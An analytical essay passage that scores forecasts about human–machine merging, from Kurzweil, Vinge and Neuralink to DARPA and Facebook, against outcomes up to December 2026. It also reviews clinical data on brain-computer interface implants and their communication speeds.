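Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse than his predictions for 2009, with 24 percent rated more true than false, down from 42 percent. Part of the drop may be because *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* applied a stricter deadline, but most of the failed predictions would still have been wrong with two more years.

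The table shows shares of assessments, though people often quote the 12 percent as the share of predictions that came true. Luu instead averaged the grades for each statement, on a scale where 1 is "true", 2 is "weakly true" and 5 is "false". Only three of the 105 statements (3 percent) averaged closer to "true" than to "weakly true". Averaging makes this a strict test, since a statement that 29 of 34 judges call true and five call false averages 1.59 and misses the cutoff. It also reduces the number of statements that count as false. Only 32 (30 percent) averaged 4.5 or more, although 52 percent of all the grades were "false".

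The judges agreed unanimously on five statements and called them all false. One predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through "direct-eye displays". Another predicted that such a projection could fool someone into thinking that a distant person was in the room. The other three predicted that an artificial sense of touch would be widely available, fully convincing, popular for medical examinations and sex, and often preferred to the real thing even when a human partner was nearby.

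These five mistakes largely stem from one assumption. *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* argues that Kurzweil expected computer images to overlay everything people saw by 2019, and built many other predictions on that expectation. His prediction about phone calls depended on the displays, so it failed when they didn't arrive. The 105 statements therefore provide fewer than 105 independent tests, and the 52 percent measures Kurzweil's judgement less precisely than a sample of 3,078 suggests.

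The statements the judges rated most accurate were unrelated to humans merging with technology. The prediction that an underclass would still exist averaged 1.3. The prediction that privacy would remain a major political issue, with nearly everything people did stored in a database, averaged 1.4.

### Bodies, eyes and software

A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but had predicted software much more accurately. To test this, each of his predictions relevant to humans merging with technology is scored below, first on whether it was true in 2019 and then on where things stood in December 2026.

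| Prediction for 2019 | Kind | Verdict for 2019 | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers largely invisible, and embedded in furniture, clothing and bodies | Hardware | Miss | Still untrue |
| Displays in glasses or contact lenses in routine use | Hardware | Miss | Some glasses on sale, but not routine |
| Cochlear implants in wide use | Implant | Hit | True |
| Retinal and neural implants in limited use | Implant | Hit | True |
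| Life expectancy above 100 | Biology | Miss | Still untrue |
| Translation programs routine in conversation | Software | Unscorable | True |
| People beginning to have deep relationships with automated personalities | Software | Unscorable | True |
| Computer artists in all the arts | Software | Miss | Largely true |
| Most learning through simulated teachers | Software | Miss | Still untrue |
| Speech and gestures in place of keyboards | Software | Miss | Still untrue |

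The suggestion would have looked weak in 2019, because the only clearly correct predictions in the table were about implants. Progress in AI since 2020 has made it look stronger. Programs that write, paint and compose are in common use, people hold conversations through machine translation, and some form attachments to chatbots. Three of the five software predictions have moved from false or doubtful to true or largely true, but none of the hardware or biology predictions that failed in 2019 has come true since.

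Ten hand-picked statements are a small sample, however, and two of the software predictions still have not come true, even though programs can now tutor a student or follow spoken instructions. These predictions required most people to give up teachers and keyboards, respectively. Kurzweil was better at predicting software's abilities than at predicting which habits people would drop because of them.

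Kurzweil's two correct predictions about implants both concerned restorative devices, and neither was daring. Surgeons were already fitting cochlear implants when he wrote, and he predicted that few people would use retinal and neural implants. His failed predictions were that healthy people would have computers in their bodies and would "routinely use three‐dimensional displays built into their glasses, or contact lenses". Neither had happened seven years after the predicted date.

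Life expectancy is the clearest case of a computing trend misapplied to biology. Kurzweil predicted that lifespan would rise "to over one hundred" by 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) gives the latest American figure that year as 78.9. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and he expected this gain to accelerate to more than a year within ten years. Luu found that the actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

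### Ten years early, or twice as slow?

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say his predictions are right but about ten years early. A rival explanation is that everything takes twice as long as he expects. One reader of the 2019 results gave the first idea a 15 percent chance and the second 25 percent, leaving 60 percent for neither.

Kurzweil made his predictions for 2009 ten years ahead, so they can't distinguish a ten-year delay from a doubling of the time, since both lead to 2019. A prediction for 2009 that was still unfulfilled well after 2019 would count against both ideas. One example is the prediction that people would have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. In 2026 a well-equipped person might have a phone, a watch, a pair of earphones and perhaps a ring, which is fewer than a dozen unless each processor core counts as a computer. The slippage ratio for that prediction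 is at least 2.7, since 27 years have passed instead of ten.

Kurzweil's prediction about translating telephones fits the idea that his forecasts came true late much better. He expected people to use them commonly by 2009, and defended the prediction by pointing to phone apps released in the last months of that year. Those apps were a novelty then and became dependable about a decade later. Adding ten years to his predicted dates would have worked well for translation but badly for wearable computers.

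The two ideas give different dates for the 2019 predictions, 2029 and 2039. If routine eye displays are only ten years late, they should arrive within three years. Even if they do, the test will favor Kurzweil, because most of his predictions stay true once they come true, so waiting longer can only improve his score. A forecaster who named the right inventions in the wrong order, at random dates, would also look better every decade.

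In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that by 2011 life expectancy would be rising by more than a year each year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, so the event was 13 years away, compared with ten when he first predicted it. Adding ten years to the original date or doubling the original wait would not have corrected the forecast, because both give 2021, eight years before his revised date.

### What is due by 2029

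Kurzweil's account of 2029 contains the strongest forecasts about merging that will fall due soon. It predicts high-bandwidth connections to the brain and neural implants that enhance perception, memory and reasoning. The forecast is still open. A generous judge could count it as correct if such implants were merely on offer, because Kurzweil wrote that they would be "becoming available", not that most people would have one. The forecasts for the 2030s and 2045 assume much wider use.

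The bet with Kapor also runs until 2029. When Rennie wrote about it in 2010, neuroscientists and AI researchers were objecting that no one had any idea how to build such a machine. Conversational AI has since made Kurzweil's side look far stronger. But Kurzweil expected researchers to succeed by reverse engineering the brain, whereas the programs that now hold human-like conversations came from training neural networks on large amounts of text. A win for Kurzweil would therefore not be evidence that the forecasts about brains and implants are on schedule.

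### The Soul Catcher

In 1996 Chris Winter, the head of British Telecom's artificial life team, forecast a chip behind the eye that would record a whole life. Science Musings' *Immortality for everyone on a chip of silicon* reports that he thought such an implant would be possible within 30 years and would automatically record every thought and sensation. The wearer of the Soul Catcher, as Winter nicknamed it, could relive the past, or somebody else could experience it after the wearer's death. In The Irish Times' *A la recherche du temps perdu*, Winter called this "the end of death, immortality in the truest sense."

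The forecast's thirty years, counted from the summer of 1996, ended in the summer of 2026, and no such chip exists. The forecast was wrong even on the lenient reading, which required only a single experimental implant. The difficulty is recording thoughts rather than storing them, since a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold many days of video. Winter's chip was to sit in the optic nerve, which carries signals from the retina to the brain. A perfect recording of that nerve would capture what the eye saw, but not what the person heard, felt or thought.

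British Telecom's engineers later demonstrated a more modest device that needed no surgery. The Irish Times' *Chip could serve as a walking mind* describes a laptop connected to glasses with a tiny screen on one lens, meant to remind people with Alzheimer's disease where they were going. *SenseCam* (Hodges, Williams and colleagues, 2006) presented a small camera worn all day. It logged data from its sensors and took still pictures, which the wearer could look through later to recall forgotten events.

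Well before 2026, people had a machine that recorded their day and helped them remember it. Winter's forecast was therefore roughly right about memory aids but wrong about implants. There was little reason to operate on someone's eye when a camera on a cord would record the same scene.

### Warwick's implants

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, tried to merge with technology himself. In 1998 a surgeon placed a silicon chip under the skin of his forearm. The Independent's *Professor has world's first silicon chip implant* said the implant raised the prospect of a "man-machine cyborg". The purpose was to study how people might control computer-run buildings. The chip identified Warwick to the building, as a card in his pocket could have done, so it gave him no ability that a healthy person lacked.

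In a second operation, in 2002, surgeons connected an array of 100 electrodes to a nerve in Warwick's arm, and Warwick used the signals to move a robotic hand. In another test, signals from ultrasonic sensors let a blindfolded Warwick judge the distance of objects. This was about as close as anyone had come to an enhancement implant, but it still fell short in function because a person with open eyes judges distance better.

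Warwick later forecast that people with implants would surpass everyone else, who would become a kind of subspecies. This forecast can't be scored because he didn't specify which ability to measure or what share of the population must have it. The experiments did show that healthy people will volunteer for such an operation, and a forecast that "someone" would connect their nervous system to a computer came true in 2002. Hardly any healthy people have done the same in the more than two decades since.

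### Fresco and Vinge

In *Looking Forward* (1969), the industrial designer Jacque Fresco described a world a hundred years later in which every newborn receives a finger-sized computer in the brain. The forecast is open until 2069, but it is unlikely to come true because it covers every newborn, and any exception would make it false. Fresco also suggested that computers could be running the entire economy by 1979.

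In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge forecast that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might happen. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Or the interface between people and computers might become so intimate that the users could reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent.

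Of Vinge's four routes, only the interface route involves humans merging with machines, and it had not happened by 2023, when the thirty years ran out. Vinge needed only one of the routes to work, so this alone doesn't make his forecast a miss. The broader forecast is open until the end of 2030. Since 1993 the first route has advanced much faster than the interface route, so Vinge could be right about superhuman intelligence without anyone having merged with it.

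Vinge's interface route is also hard to assess because it is loosely worded. He did not require surgery, and thought a person working closely with a computer could be a step towards superhuman intelligence. Someone in 2026 who solves a hard problem with an AI system might therefore seem to qualify, even if the system could have solved it alone.

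## Targets set by companies and research agencies

Unlike Kurzweil or the RAND panels, a company that announces a date for its own product can affect the result. It decides how many people to put on the project, and it knows which prototypes already work. Both advantages should make its dates more accurate. But a company also gains from naming an early date, which can attract investors and engineers before there is anything to sell.

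The table covers eight such targets. Ratios marked "at least" belong to targets that nobody had met by 5 December 2026.

| Stated | Target | Due | Position in December 2026 | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | DARPA: implant linking up to a million neurons to a computer | July 2021 | Miss; no such implant | At least 2.3 |
| April 2017 | Neuralink: product for severe brain injuries on the market | April 2021 | Miss; implant still in trials | At least 2.4 |
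| April 2017 | Neuralink: technology usable by people with no disability | April 2025 to April 2027 | Open | None yet |
| April 2017 | Facebook: typing 100 words a minute from the brain, without surgery | April 2019 | Miss; dropped in July 2021 | None |
| March 2018 | DARPA: two-way brain interface without surgery | May 2023 | Unscorable; no public demonstration | None |
| July 2019 | Neuralink: first human patient | End of 2020 | Miss; happened on 28 January 2024 | 3.1 |
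| June 2025 | Neuralink: first vision implants | June 2026 | Miss; none announced | At least 1.4 |
| December 2025 | Neuralink: high-volume production and automated surgery | End of 2026 | Open | None yet |

Most of these ratios are higher than those of the RAND panels (1.1 and 1.3), but the companies didn't necessarily miss by more years, because a given delay raises the ratio more when the promised wait was short. Neuralink promised its first patient in a year and a half and was about three years late. The brain-computer link that RAND's automation panel expected within 46 years is already 16 years late.

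### Neuralink's first dates

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build brain implants. He gave its first timeline in an interview for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, which appeared on 20 April 2017 (Vijayaraghavan, *Elon Musk On Mission To Link Human Brains With Computers*, 2017). Neuralink aimed to sell a product to help with severe brain injuries, such as those from strokes or cancer, in "about four years". Musk thought people without disabilities could be using the technology in about 8 to 10 years, depending heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked for disabled people.

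The four years given in the interview ended in April 2021, when Neuralink had nothing on sale. *How Much Does Neuralink Cost in 2026?* (Hale, 2026) reports that the implant was still investigational and had no price in September 2026. By December 2026, 9.6 years had passed since the interview, so the slippage ratio is at least 2.4 (9.6 ÷ 4), and it rises by 0.25 with each further year of delay. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reports in *Neuralink临床突破加速 人机协同产业化提速* (2026) that the company plans for approval in 2029, which would make the final ratio about 3.

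This count is generous to Neuralink because, judged strictly, approval for paralysis would not meet the original target. Musk had named strokes, cancer lesions and congenital injuries, but the company designed its present implant for people with conditions such as spinal cord injury and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body.

In July 2019 Neuralink hoped to begin human trials by the end of 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk-backed Neuralink unveils brain-implant technology* (2019). Its earlier target could already not be met on that schedule, because a first patient in December 2020 would have left four months to complete the trials, win approval and start selling.

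The first operation took place on 28 January 2024, as Ashlee Vance reports in LIFE magazine's *The Merge*. A surgeon removed a circle of bone from the skull of Noland Arbaugh, whom an accident had paralysed from the neck down, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. Neuralink had allowed itself 1.46 years from July 2019 and took 4.53, a ratio of 3.1. This is the only target in the table that its maker has met, so no other target has a final ratio.

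The forecast about people with no disability is still open. Its eight-year date passed in April 2025 and its ten-year date falls in April 2027. With less than five months left and no approval even for paralysed patients, the forecast will almost certainly prove wrong. "Usable" is a weaker word than "used", but an implant that no healthy person is allowed to have is hardly usable. Musk's caveat about regulators does not excuse a missed date, because the time needed for approval was a large part of what he was estimating. In 2024 he made a much bigger forecast, that hundreds of millions of people would have the company's implants within 20 years. PC Gamer urged its readers to hold him to that forecast, which stays open until 2044.

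### Vision implants and mass production

Neuralink's second product, Blindsight, is meant to give blind people some sight. A camera sends images wirelessly to an implant, which stimulates the visual cortex so the person sees spots of light. In June 2025 Musk said the company would do its first vision implants in "the next six to 12 months". AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* traces the statement to a talk at Y Combinator, a start-up investor.

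The twelve months ended in June 2026 without an announced implant. In November, Edwards (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says Neuralink's Blindsight device is ready to restore sight* that Musk considered the engineering finished and only regulatory approval outstanding. On 3 December, Musk said the first operation was imminent. In *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*, zhangguanghua (2026) notes that Neuralink had not registered any trial for restoring vision. The FDA had given Blindsight "breakthrough" status in 2024, which speeds up the review but isn't approval. The ratio of elapsed time to forecast time is at least 1.4 using the far end of Musk's range and at least 2.8 using the near end.

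Blindsight still looks possible, though late, because another team has already implanted a similar device in people. Laws (2026) reports in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* that surgeons at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago have implanted a wireless device from the Illinois Institute of Technology in three blind patients. Like Blindsight, it stimulates the visual cortex. Its developers compare the result to looking through the holes of a colander, and it doesn't replace a cane or a guide dog. The device has been in development for almost thirty years, which suggests that the range of six to twelve months for Blindsight was very optimistic.

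On 31 December 2025 Musk wrote that Neuralink would start "high-volume production" in 2026 and move to almost entirely automated surgery. He gave no number, but in The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients*, Carolina Aguilar, who runs the rival company INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, suggested hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands. Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, and on 2 December it was advertising for a head of manufacturing.

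This target has 26 days left, and its wording makes it easy for Neuralink to meet. CFi.CN reports that the company planned to start its high-volume line at the end of the year. If the line opens in the last week of December, Neuralink will have "started", no matter how much the line produces. Aguilar reads the target as requiring production of hundreds of implants a year, and there is no public sign of that. The surgical part of the target is even vaguer, because a robot was already placing the threads in the first operation.

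### Facebook's cap

In April 2017, Facebook's *F8 2017* (2017) announced a goal of typing 100 words a minute "straight from your brain", five times as fast as on a phone, using wearable sensors that could be mass-produced and needed no surgery. It gave no deadline, but Regina Dugan, who ran the project, said in a post quoted by MacRumors (2017) that over the next two years Facebook would be building systems to demonstrate the speed. Her team was more cautious in Scientific American's *Facebook Launches "Moon Shot" Effort to Decode Speech Direct from the Brain*. The team hoped to have a good idea within two years of what technology was needed, and gave no date for a prototype.

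The table uses Dugan's version, the only one with both a speed and a time period. Most people would have expected a demonstration by April 2019, although "will be building" could mean only that work would be in progress.

The plan was to shine laser light through the skull and examine what came back. Most photons scatter so often in the head that they carry little information about their path, so the cap would count only those that had scattered a few times. Changes in that light were supposed to show groups of neurons firing as the wearer prepared to speak. Dugan said the sensors would have to resolve details a millimetre across and take about 300 readings a second.

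In July 2021, Facebook's *BCI milestone* said the company was "no longer pursuing" a way to type by imagining words. By then it had a wearable prototype that measured blood oxygen in the brain, an indirect sign of activity that changes over seconds. The company turned to wristbands that pick up signals going from the brain to the hand. The post describes the original project as a long-term effort, which fits the announcement that set no deadline much better than Dugan's two-year timeline.

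Facebook's project was aimed at healthy users, but its cap never worked well enough to sell. The company's funding also helped a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) develop an implant for a man who could not speak. Strokes more than 16 years earlier had left him without speech and nearly paralysed. With electrodes on the surface of his brain, he could produce words on a screen by trying to say them. Facebook said it had no interest in selling anything that required implanted electrodes.

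Kernel, another start-up of the period, also changed its product, from implants to headsets that measure brain activity from outside the skull. Kernel has no slippage ratio because it switched to a different device, but the switch is some evidence that the implant was harder to develop than its founder expected.

### DARPA's two programmes

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sets targets for work that it pays others to do. In January 2016 it announced a programme to develop an implant of about one cubic centimetre that could connect with up to a million neurons, as Defense One's *DARPA looks to develop a high-res brain-computer interface* (2016) reported. In its announcement, the agency said it expected to spend up to $65 million over four years. It did not award the contracts until July 2017, when DARPA (2017) named six teams, four working on vision and two on hearing and speech.

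Counting the four years from the contracts, which favours DARPA, the implant was due in July 2021. By December 2026, 9.4 years had passed since the contracts, so the ratio of actual to forecast time was at least 2.3. The phrase "up to a million" would technically cover a device that reached a thousand neurons, but that would not have required a new programme. For comparison, Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes.

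DARPA describes the second programme, announced in March 2018, as developing non-surgical interfaces that could help "able-bodied service members" control drones or defend computer networks. Cebul (2018) reported that the four-year project was to end with a two-way system working with military equipment. DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) names the six organisations that received funding in May 2019. Krishnan Thyagarajan, one of the team leaders, called the schedule "aggressive" in IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*.

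No such demonstration had become public by December 2026. The target cannot be scored, because the military can keep a successful test secret. If the test never happened, the ratio is at least 1.8.

Projects can also run out of money before the science is finished. From 2009 DARPA gave Ted Berger of the University of Southern California millions of dollars for an implant to improve memory, and his team spent six years testing it in rats and primates. Codon's *DARPA Neurotechnology* reports that no money was left for human trials until Musk wrote a cheque for $1 million.

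### How the sceptics did

Several journalists and scientists made their own forecasts within days of Musk's interview, so both sides can be scored over the same years. Antonio Regalado was the bluntest, in MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It*. Musk had suggested that healthy people could be getting implants within eight to ten years, and Regalado wrote, "And I say it's not going to happen." Under the rules applied to Musk, Regalado's forecast stays open until April 2027, after which it will almost certainly count as correct.

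Regalado sensibly looked at how long a comparable device had taken to win approval. NeuroPace, founded in 1997 to make an implant that detects and stops epileptic seizures, won approval 16 years later, in 2013. Based on that one case, Neuralink, founded in 2016, would win approval in 2032. If approval comes in 2029, that estimate will have been three years too late and Musk's target eight years too early.

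Regalado also correctly doubted that Facebook would meet its two-year target. He had asked Krishna Shenoy of Stanford, whose team had just set a record of eight words a minute with electrodes inside the brains of paralysed volunteers. Shenoy replied that most people in the field would not expect a device outside the skull even to approach the performance of implanted sensors, and Facebook's prototype provided no evidence against that view.

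The neuroscientist Sliman Bensmaia said in The Verge's *Elon Musk's dreams of merging AI and brains* that a four-year timeline for Neuralink's medical product was "basically impossible", and he was right. He thought ten years would be very ambitious and decades would be reasonable. Approval in 2029, 12 years after he spoke, would fall between those two.

Neuralink's team had talked about recording a million neurons at once, when the best devices had about 100 electrodes. Lee Miller, who worked on brain interfaces for spinal cord injury, thought the company had a chance of reaching 10,000 in four to eight years, but not much beyond that. His forecast was if anything too optimistic, since the eight years ended in April 2025 and the company's implant has about 1,000 electrodes.

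Wait But Why put the maximum number of neurons recorded in 2017 at about 500, using a couple of hundred electrodes, and gave two possible growth rates. If the number doubled every 18 months, as with computer chips, it would have reached about 43,000 by December 2026. At the historical rate of doubling every 7.4 years, it would have reached about 1,200. Neuralink's implant, with 1,024 electrodes, records perhaps 1,000 to 2,500 neurons, depending on how many each electrode picks up. So far, Neuralink is close to the historical trend it aimed to beat.

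The sceptics' forecasts were least accurate on speech. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist at the University of Toronto, told The Verge that it was almost impossible to gather enough data to train a program to decode language. Even if a volunteer spent two years thinking different thoughts, he argued, the next patient's brain might encode them differently. Yet the UCSF team needed only dozens of hours of attempted speech from its patient. It succeeded partly by using a language model to correct errors based on the likely order of words. Later implants have decoded speech several times faster than the 2017 record.

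Richards was right about thoughts, as nothing since the UCSF decoder has shown that a machine can pick up whatever a person happens to be thinking. The engineers solved an easier problem by reading the brain's commands to the muscles used in speaking. This is similar to controlling a robotic arm, which Richards had considered feasible. His point about starting again with each patient may be weakening. In October 2026 Neuralink published a post about training on 50,000 hours of brain data, which could give each new user's decoder a head start.

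*Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (Axios, 2019) reported that Kenneth Shepard of Columbia University called implants in healthy people a long shot in the near future, a view that has held up. The article also described medical uses for blindness and paralysis as beyond even the best scientists, but two years later the UCSF patient was communicating through his implant.

Randolph Nudo, a brain-implant researcher who had once owned the name Neuralink, warned in Live Science's *Elon Musk's New Brain-Hacking Company Faces Long Odds* that a device for so few patients would struggle to make the profit investors would expect. Neuralink has since raised $650 million in a single round, according to Contrary Research, and its president says more than 10,000 people are on its waiting list. Nudo could still be right about profits, since the company has no product to sell.

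Some sceptical forecasts are as vague as the enthusiasts'. Miller doubted that implants would become "a gaming interface in this century". Arbaugh already plays chess with his, so taken literally, the forecast could be counted as wrong after seven years. But Miller was talking about people without disabilities, for whom surgery is hardly worth the risk, and on that reading the forecast is open until 2100. Ramez Naam, a novelist sympathetic to the technology, thought it might be 50 years before people began getting implants for reasons other than disability, and hoped he was wrong.

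### Are these dates forecasts at all?

Developers defend an ambitious date as a goal, and say that announcing it helps attract the people and money the work needs. Neuralink's 2019 presentation was openly a recruiting event. *Elon Musk says Neuralink plans 2020 human test of brain-computer interface* quotes Musk as saying there that he hoped, "aspirationally", to have the device in a patient. Even the critics saw some value in this. Nudo thought Musk's publicity could be a godsend for brain research, and Adam Gazzaley, a UCSF neuroscientist who had no part in Facebook's project, welcomed the company's money when government grants for risky work were hard to get.

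The defence fits some of Musk's statements better than others. In 2017 Neuralink was "aiming" to have a medical product in four years, and in 2019 it "hoped" for a patient. But Musk also said he thought healthy people could use the technology in eight to ten years, which is an estimate. If anything, the wording has become firmer as the missed dates have accumulated. The more recent statements are plain predictions that Neuralink "will" start high-volume production and that "we'll be doing" vision implants.

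A date can also be useful to the company and still mislead the people who rely on it. Bensmaia worried that stroke patients would hear "four years" and start counting the years. The date could mislead them whether Musk meant it as a goal or a forecast.

Readers can treat such dates as goals and adjust them. Neuralink took three times as long as planned to reach its first patient, and applying that ratio to its four-year target gives 2029, the same year as the reported plan for approval. The ratio comes from one completed target at one company, so the match may be luck. The method also assumes that the device will eventually arrive. Facebook's cap, which had a two-year target, never did, so no multiplier would have given a correct date.

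## The clinical record of brain implants

In December 1998, about eighteen years before Musk founded Neuralink, a stroke patient became the first person with a long-term implant for decoding brain signals. Researchers have since tested such implants in dozens of people, and the results are better evidence of what the devices can do than any company's schedule. The results are good and improving, but nearly all concern patients regaining abilities lost to illness or injury.

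### How a decoding implant works

A BCI of this kind records neurons, works out what the person is trying to do, and passes the result to a device that does it. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe one in detail. Their patient, known as T15, has ALS. He can move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck, but only people used to interpreting him can follow his speech. In 2023 surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles used in speaking. His muscles no longer respond properly, but the neurons still fire when he tries to talk. The system turns that activity into words in four steps:

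1. Each electrode picks up the tiny voltage spikes of nearby neurons. Every 20 milliseconds a computer adds up the spikes and measures the strength of the signal.
2. A neural network, trained on sentences T15 has already tried to say, estimates which of the 39 sounds of American English he is attempting. It produces a new estimate every 80 milliseconds.
3. Language models search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the likeliest sentence that fits those sounds.
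4. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on T15's own, from before his illness, can read them out.

The final version of a sentence typically appears a little under two seconds after he stops. The same electrodes let him move a cursor by imagining hand movements and click by imagining a squeeze.

The system works only when T15 tries to do something, because it picks up the commands his brain sends to his muscles and carries them out another way. The definition in *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (Dohle, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) likewise covers only implants that record a person's intention to move or speak. Such an implant can replace a hand or a voice, but nothing in its design would improve memory or reasoning.

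Electrodes differ in how close they get to the neurons. In *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces*, Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal found that 38 of 67 patients had arrays like T15's, whose needles enter the brain and can detect individual cells. Another 15 had sheets of electrodes resting on the brain's surface, which record the combined activity of many neurons but cause a weaker tissue reaction. Ten had the Stentrode, which a surgeon threads through the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the brain, without opening the skull. The other four had a glass cone that nerve fibres grow into.

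### Implants that stimulate

Cochlear implants and deep brain stimulators send signals into the nervous system rather than reading signals from it. A deep brain stimulator has a battery-powered pulse generator, usually under the skin of the chest, and a wire that carries its pulses to an electrode deep in the brain. In Parkinson's disease, the pulses interfere with the abnormal brain activity behind the tremor. A doctor adjusts their strength and timing until the symptoms ease, and the device doesn't need to decode what the patient is thinking or trying to do. That is probably one reason stimulators reached ordinary patients decades before decoders did.

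Some devices, such as the NeuroPace implant for epilepsy, both record from the brain and stimulate it, but the NeuroPace detects brain activity linked to the illness, not what the patient intends.

### How many people have one

Far more people have an implant that stimulates than one that decodes.

| Type of implant | Number | Date of the count | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implants | About 736,900 devices | December 2019 | NIDCD |
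| Brain stimulators | More than 200,000 people | Published April 2026 | GAO |
| Decoding BCIs | 67 people | December 2023 | Patrick-Krueger and colleagues |
| Decoding BCIs | Fewer than 70 people | September 2024 | GAO |
| Decoding BCIs | 80 people | December 2024 | Dohle and colleagues |
| Decoding BCIs | About 150 people | June 2026 | Press reports |

Counts of people implanted with decoding BCIs seem to conflict, mainly because they describe different dates. *On the Horizon*, published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in April 2026, gives the count as "fewer than 70", but that figure was already 19 months old. It is close to the 67 counted by Patrick-Krueger and colleagues, whose data run to the end of 2023, a month before Neuralink's first operation.

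Dohle and colleagues searched the literature up to 24 December 2024. Because the same volunteer often appears in several papers, they matched patients across 112 studies and found 57 individuals. They added 23 more from conference talks, press releases, company blogs and emails from researchers. They left out cochlear implants, which don't record neural activity, and people who had electrodes in place only briefly while doctors planned other surgery.

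The press reports of June 2026 described a rise from 67 patients to about 150, which would mean about 83 new patients in two and a half years, more than in the previous twenty-five. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, so it accounts for between a quarter and a little over a third of the increase. Seven of those patients had surgery at one London hospital between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. The rest of the increase must come from other groups, including Chinese ones, or from looser counting. Including people who had electrodes on the brain for a few hours during an operation would raise the total quickly.

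All of these are counts of people who have ever had an implant, and only 31 of the 67 were still taking part in a trial at the end of 2023. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues learned of a quarter of their patients through press releases and personal contacts, so every total is probably too low.

The number of people with a BCI depends much more on the definition than on the date. Under the broad ISO/IEC definition, everyone with a brain stimulator has one, so a journalist in 2026 could correctly write that more than 200,000 people had a BCI, or that 150 did under a narrower one.

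### From three characters a minute to 56 words

Communication is the easiest ability to compare over time, because researchers report its speed. The table treats five characters as one word, as Dohle and colleagues do.

| Published | What the patient did | Patients | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Moved a cursor to letters | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2017 | Moved a cursor to letters | 1 | 4.9 |
| 2021 | Imagined handwriting | 1 | 18 |
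| 2023 | Tried to speak (1,024-word vocabulary) | 1 | 78 |
| 2023 | Tried to speak (125,000-word vocabulary) | 1 | 62 |
| 2026 | Tried to type with the fingers | 2 | 22 and 9 |
| 2026 | Tried to speak, at home | 1 | 56 |

The first figure, three characters a minute, comes from the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*. The second comes from *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, in which a woman with ALS answered questions at her own pace for 96 minutes over three days. The big increase in speed came when researchers began decoding attempted speech instead of asking patients to pick out letters with a cursor.

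These are small studies without control groups, and most compare a single patient with and without the device. The table also mixes top speeds with averages. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) had two people attempt the finger movements of ordinary typing. One reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 percent of words wrong, according to Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*. The other managed up to 47 characters a minute, less than half as fast, according to Nature Asia (2026), so the faster typist's result is a poor guide to what the next patient could expect.

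Speed has not risen since 2023, but accuracy has improved greatly. Both speech decoders published that year got roughly one word in four wrong with their full vocabularies. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, T15's decoder got 90.2 percent of words right on its second day of use, when it first had the large vocabulary. With more training data it reached 97.5 percent, and it was still that accurate more than eight months after the operation. By 2026 Card and colleagues had raised its accuracy above 99 percent.

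That last figure is for sentences T15 read from a screen. In his own conversations, he rated 53 percent of sentences as exactly right and corrected another 13 percent himself. He called 26 percent mostly correct, which leaves about 8 percent wrong. He judged strictly, marking a sentence down for "cat" instead of "cats", and he often ran several sentences together, which made errors more likely. Still, the decoder is useful but far from perfect in conversation, which is the use that matters to him.

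T15 also had to choose between speed and accuracy. When he produced sound as he tried to talk, the decoder got over 99 percent of prompted words right at about 31 words a minute. When he only mouthed the words, which he found less tiring, he reached about 50 words a minute and accuracy fell to 96.5 percent. (Those tests mostly used an older version of the decoder.)

T15's implant easily meets the standard for a restorative device. Before the implant, he communicated at 6.8 words a minute through expert interpreters, or 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. With the implant, he averaged 56 words a minute over nearly two million words. Once he and his carers could run the system without a researcher present, he used it on 364 of 397 days, and he kept a full-time job.

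The implant has not given T15 ordinary speech. Dohle and colleagues put natural conversation at 160 words a minute, nearly three times his average. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* mistakenly describes 60 words a minute as approximately the speech rate of a healthy person.

Results for movement are harder to summarise. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues list a robotic arm that let a patient feed herself in 2012, electrical stimulation that moved a paralysed man's own limb in 2016, and stimulation of paralysed legs in 2023. But only 17.9 percent of the 112 studies in Dohle's review measured a clinical outcome, such as how well someone could grasp or how much help they needed. Most reported how accurately the software decoded signals or how often the patient hit a target, and high scores on these measures don't guarantee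 that daily life gets easier for the patient.

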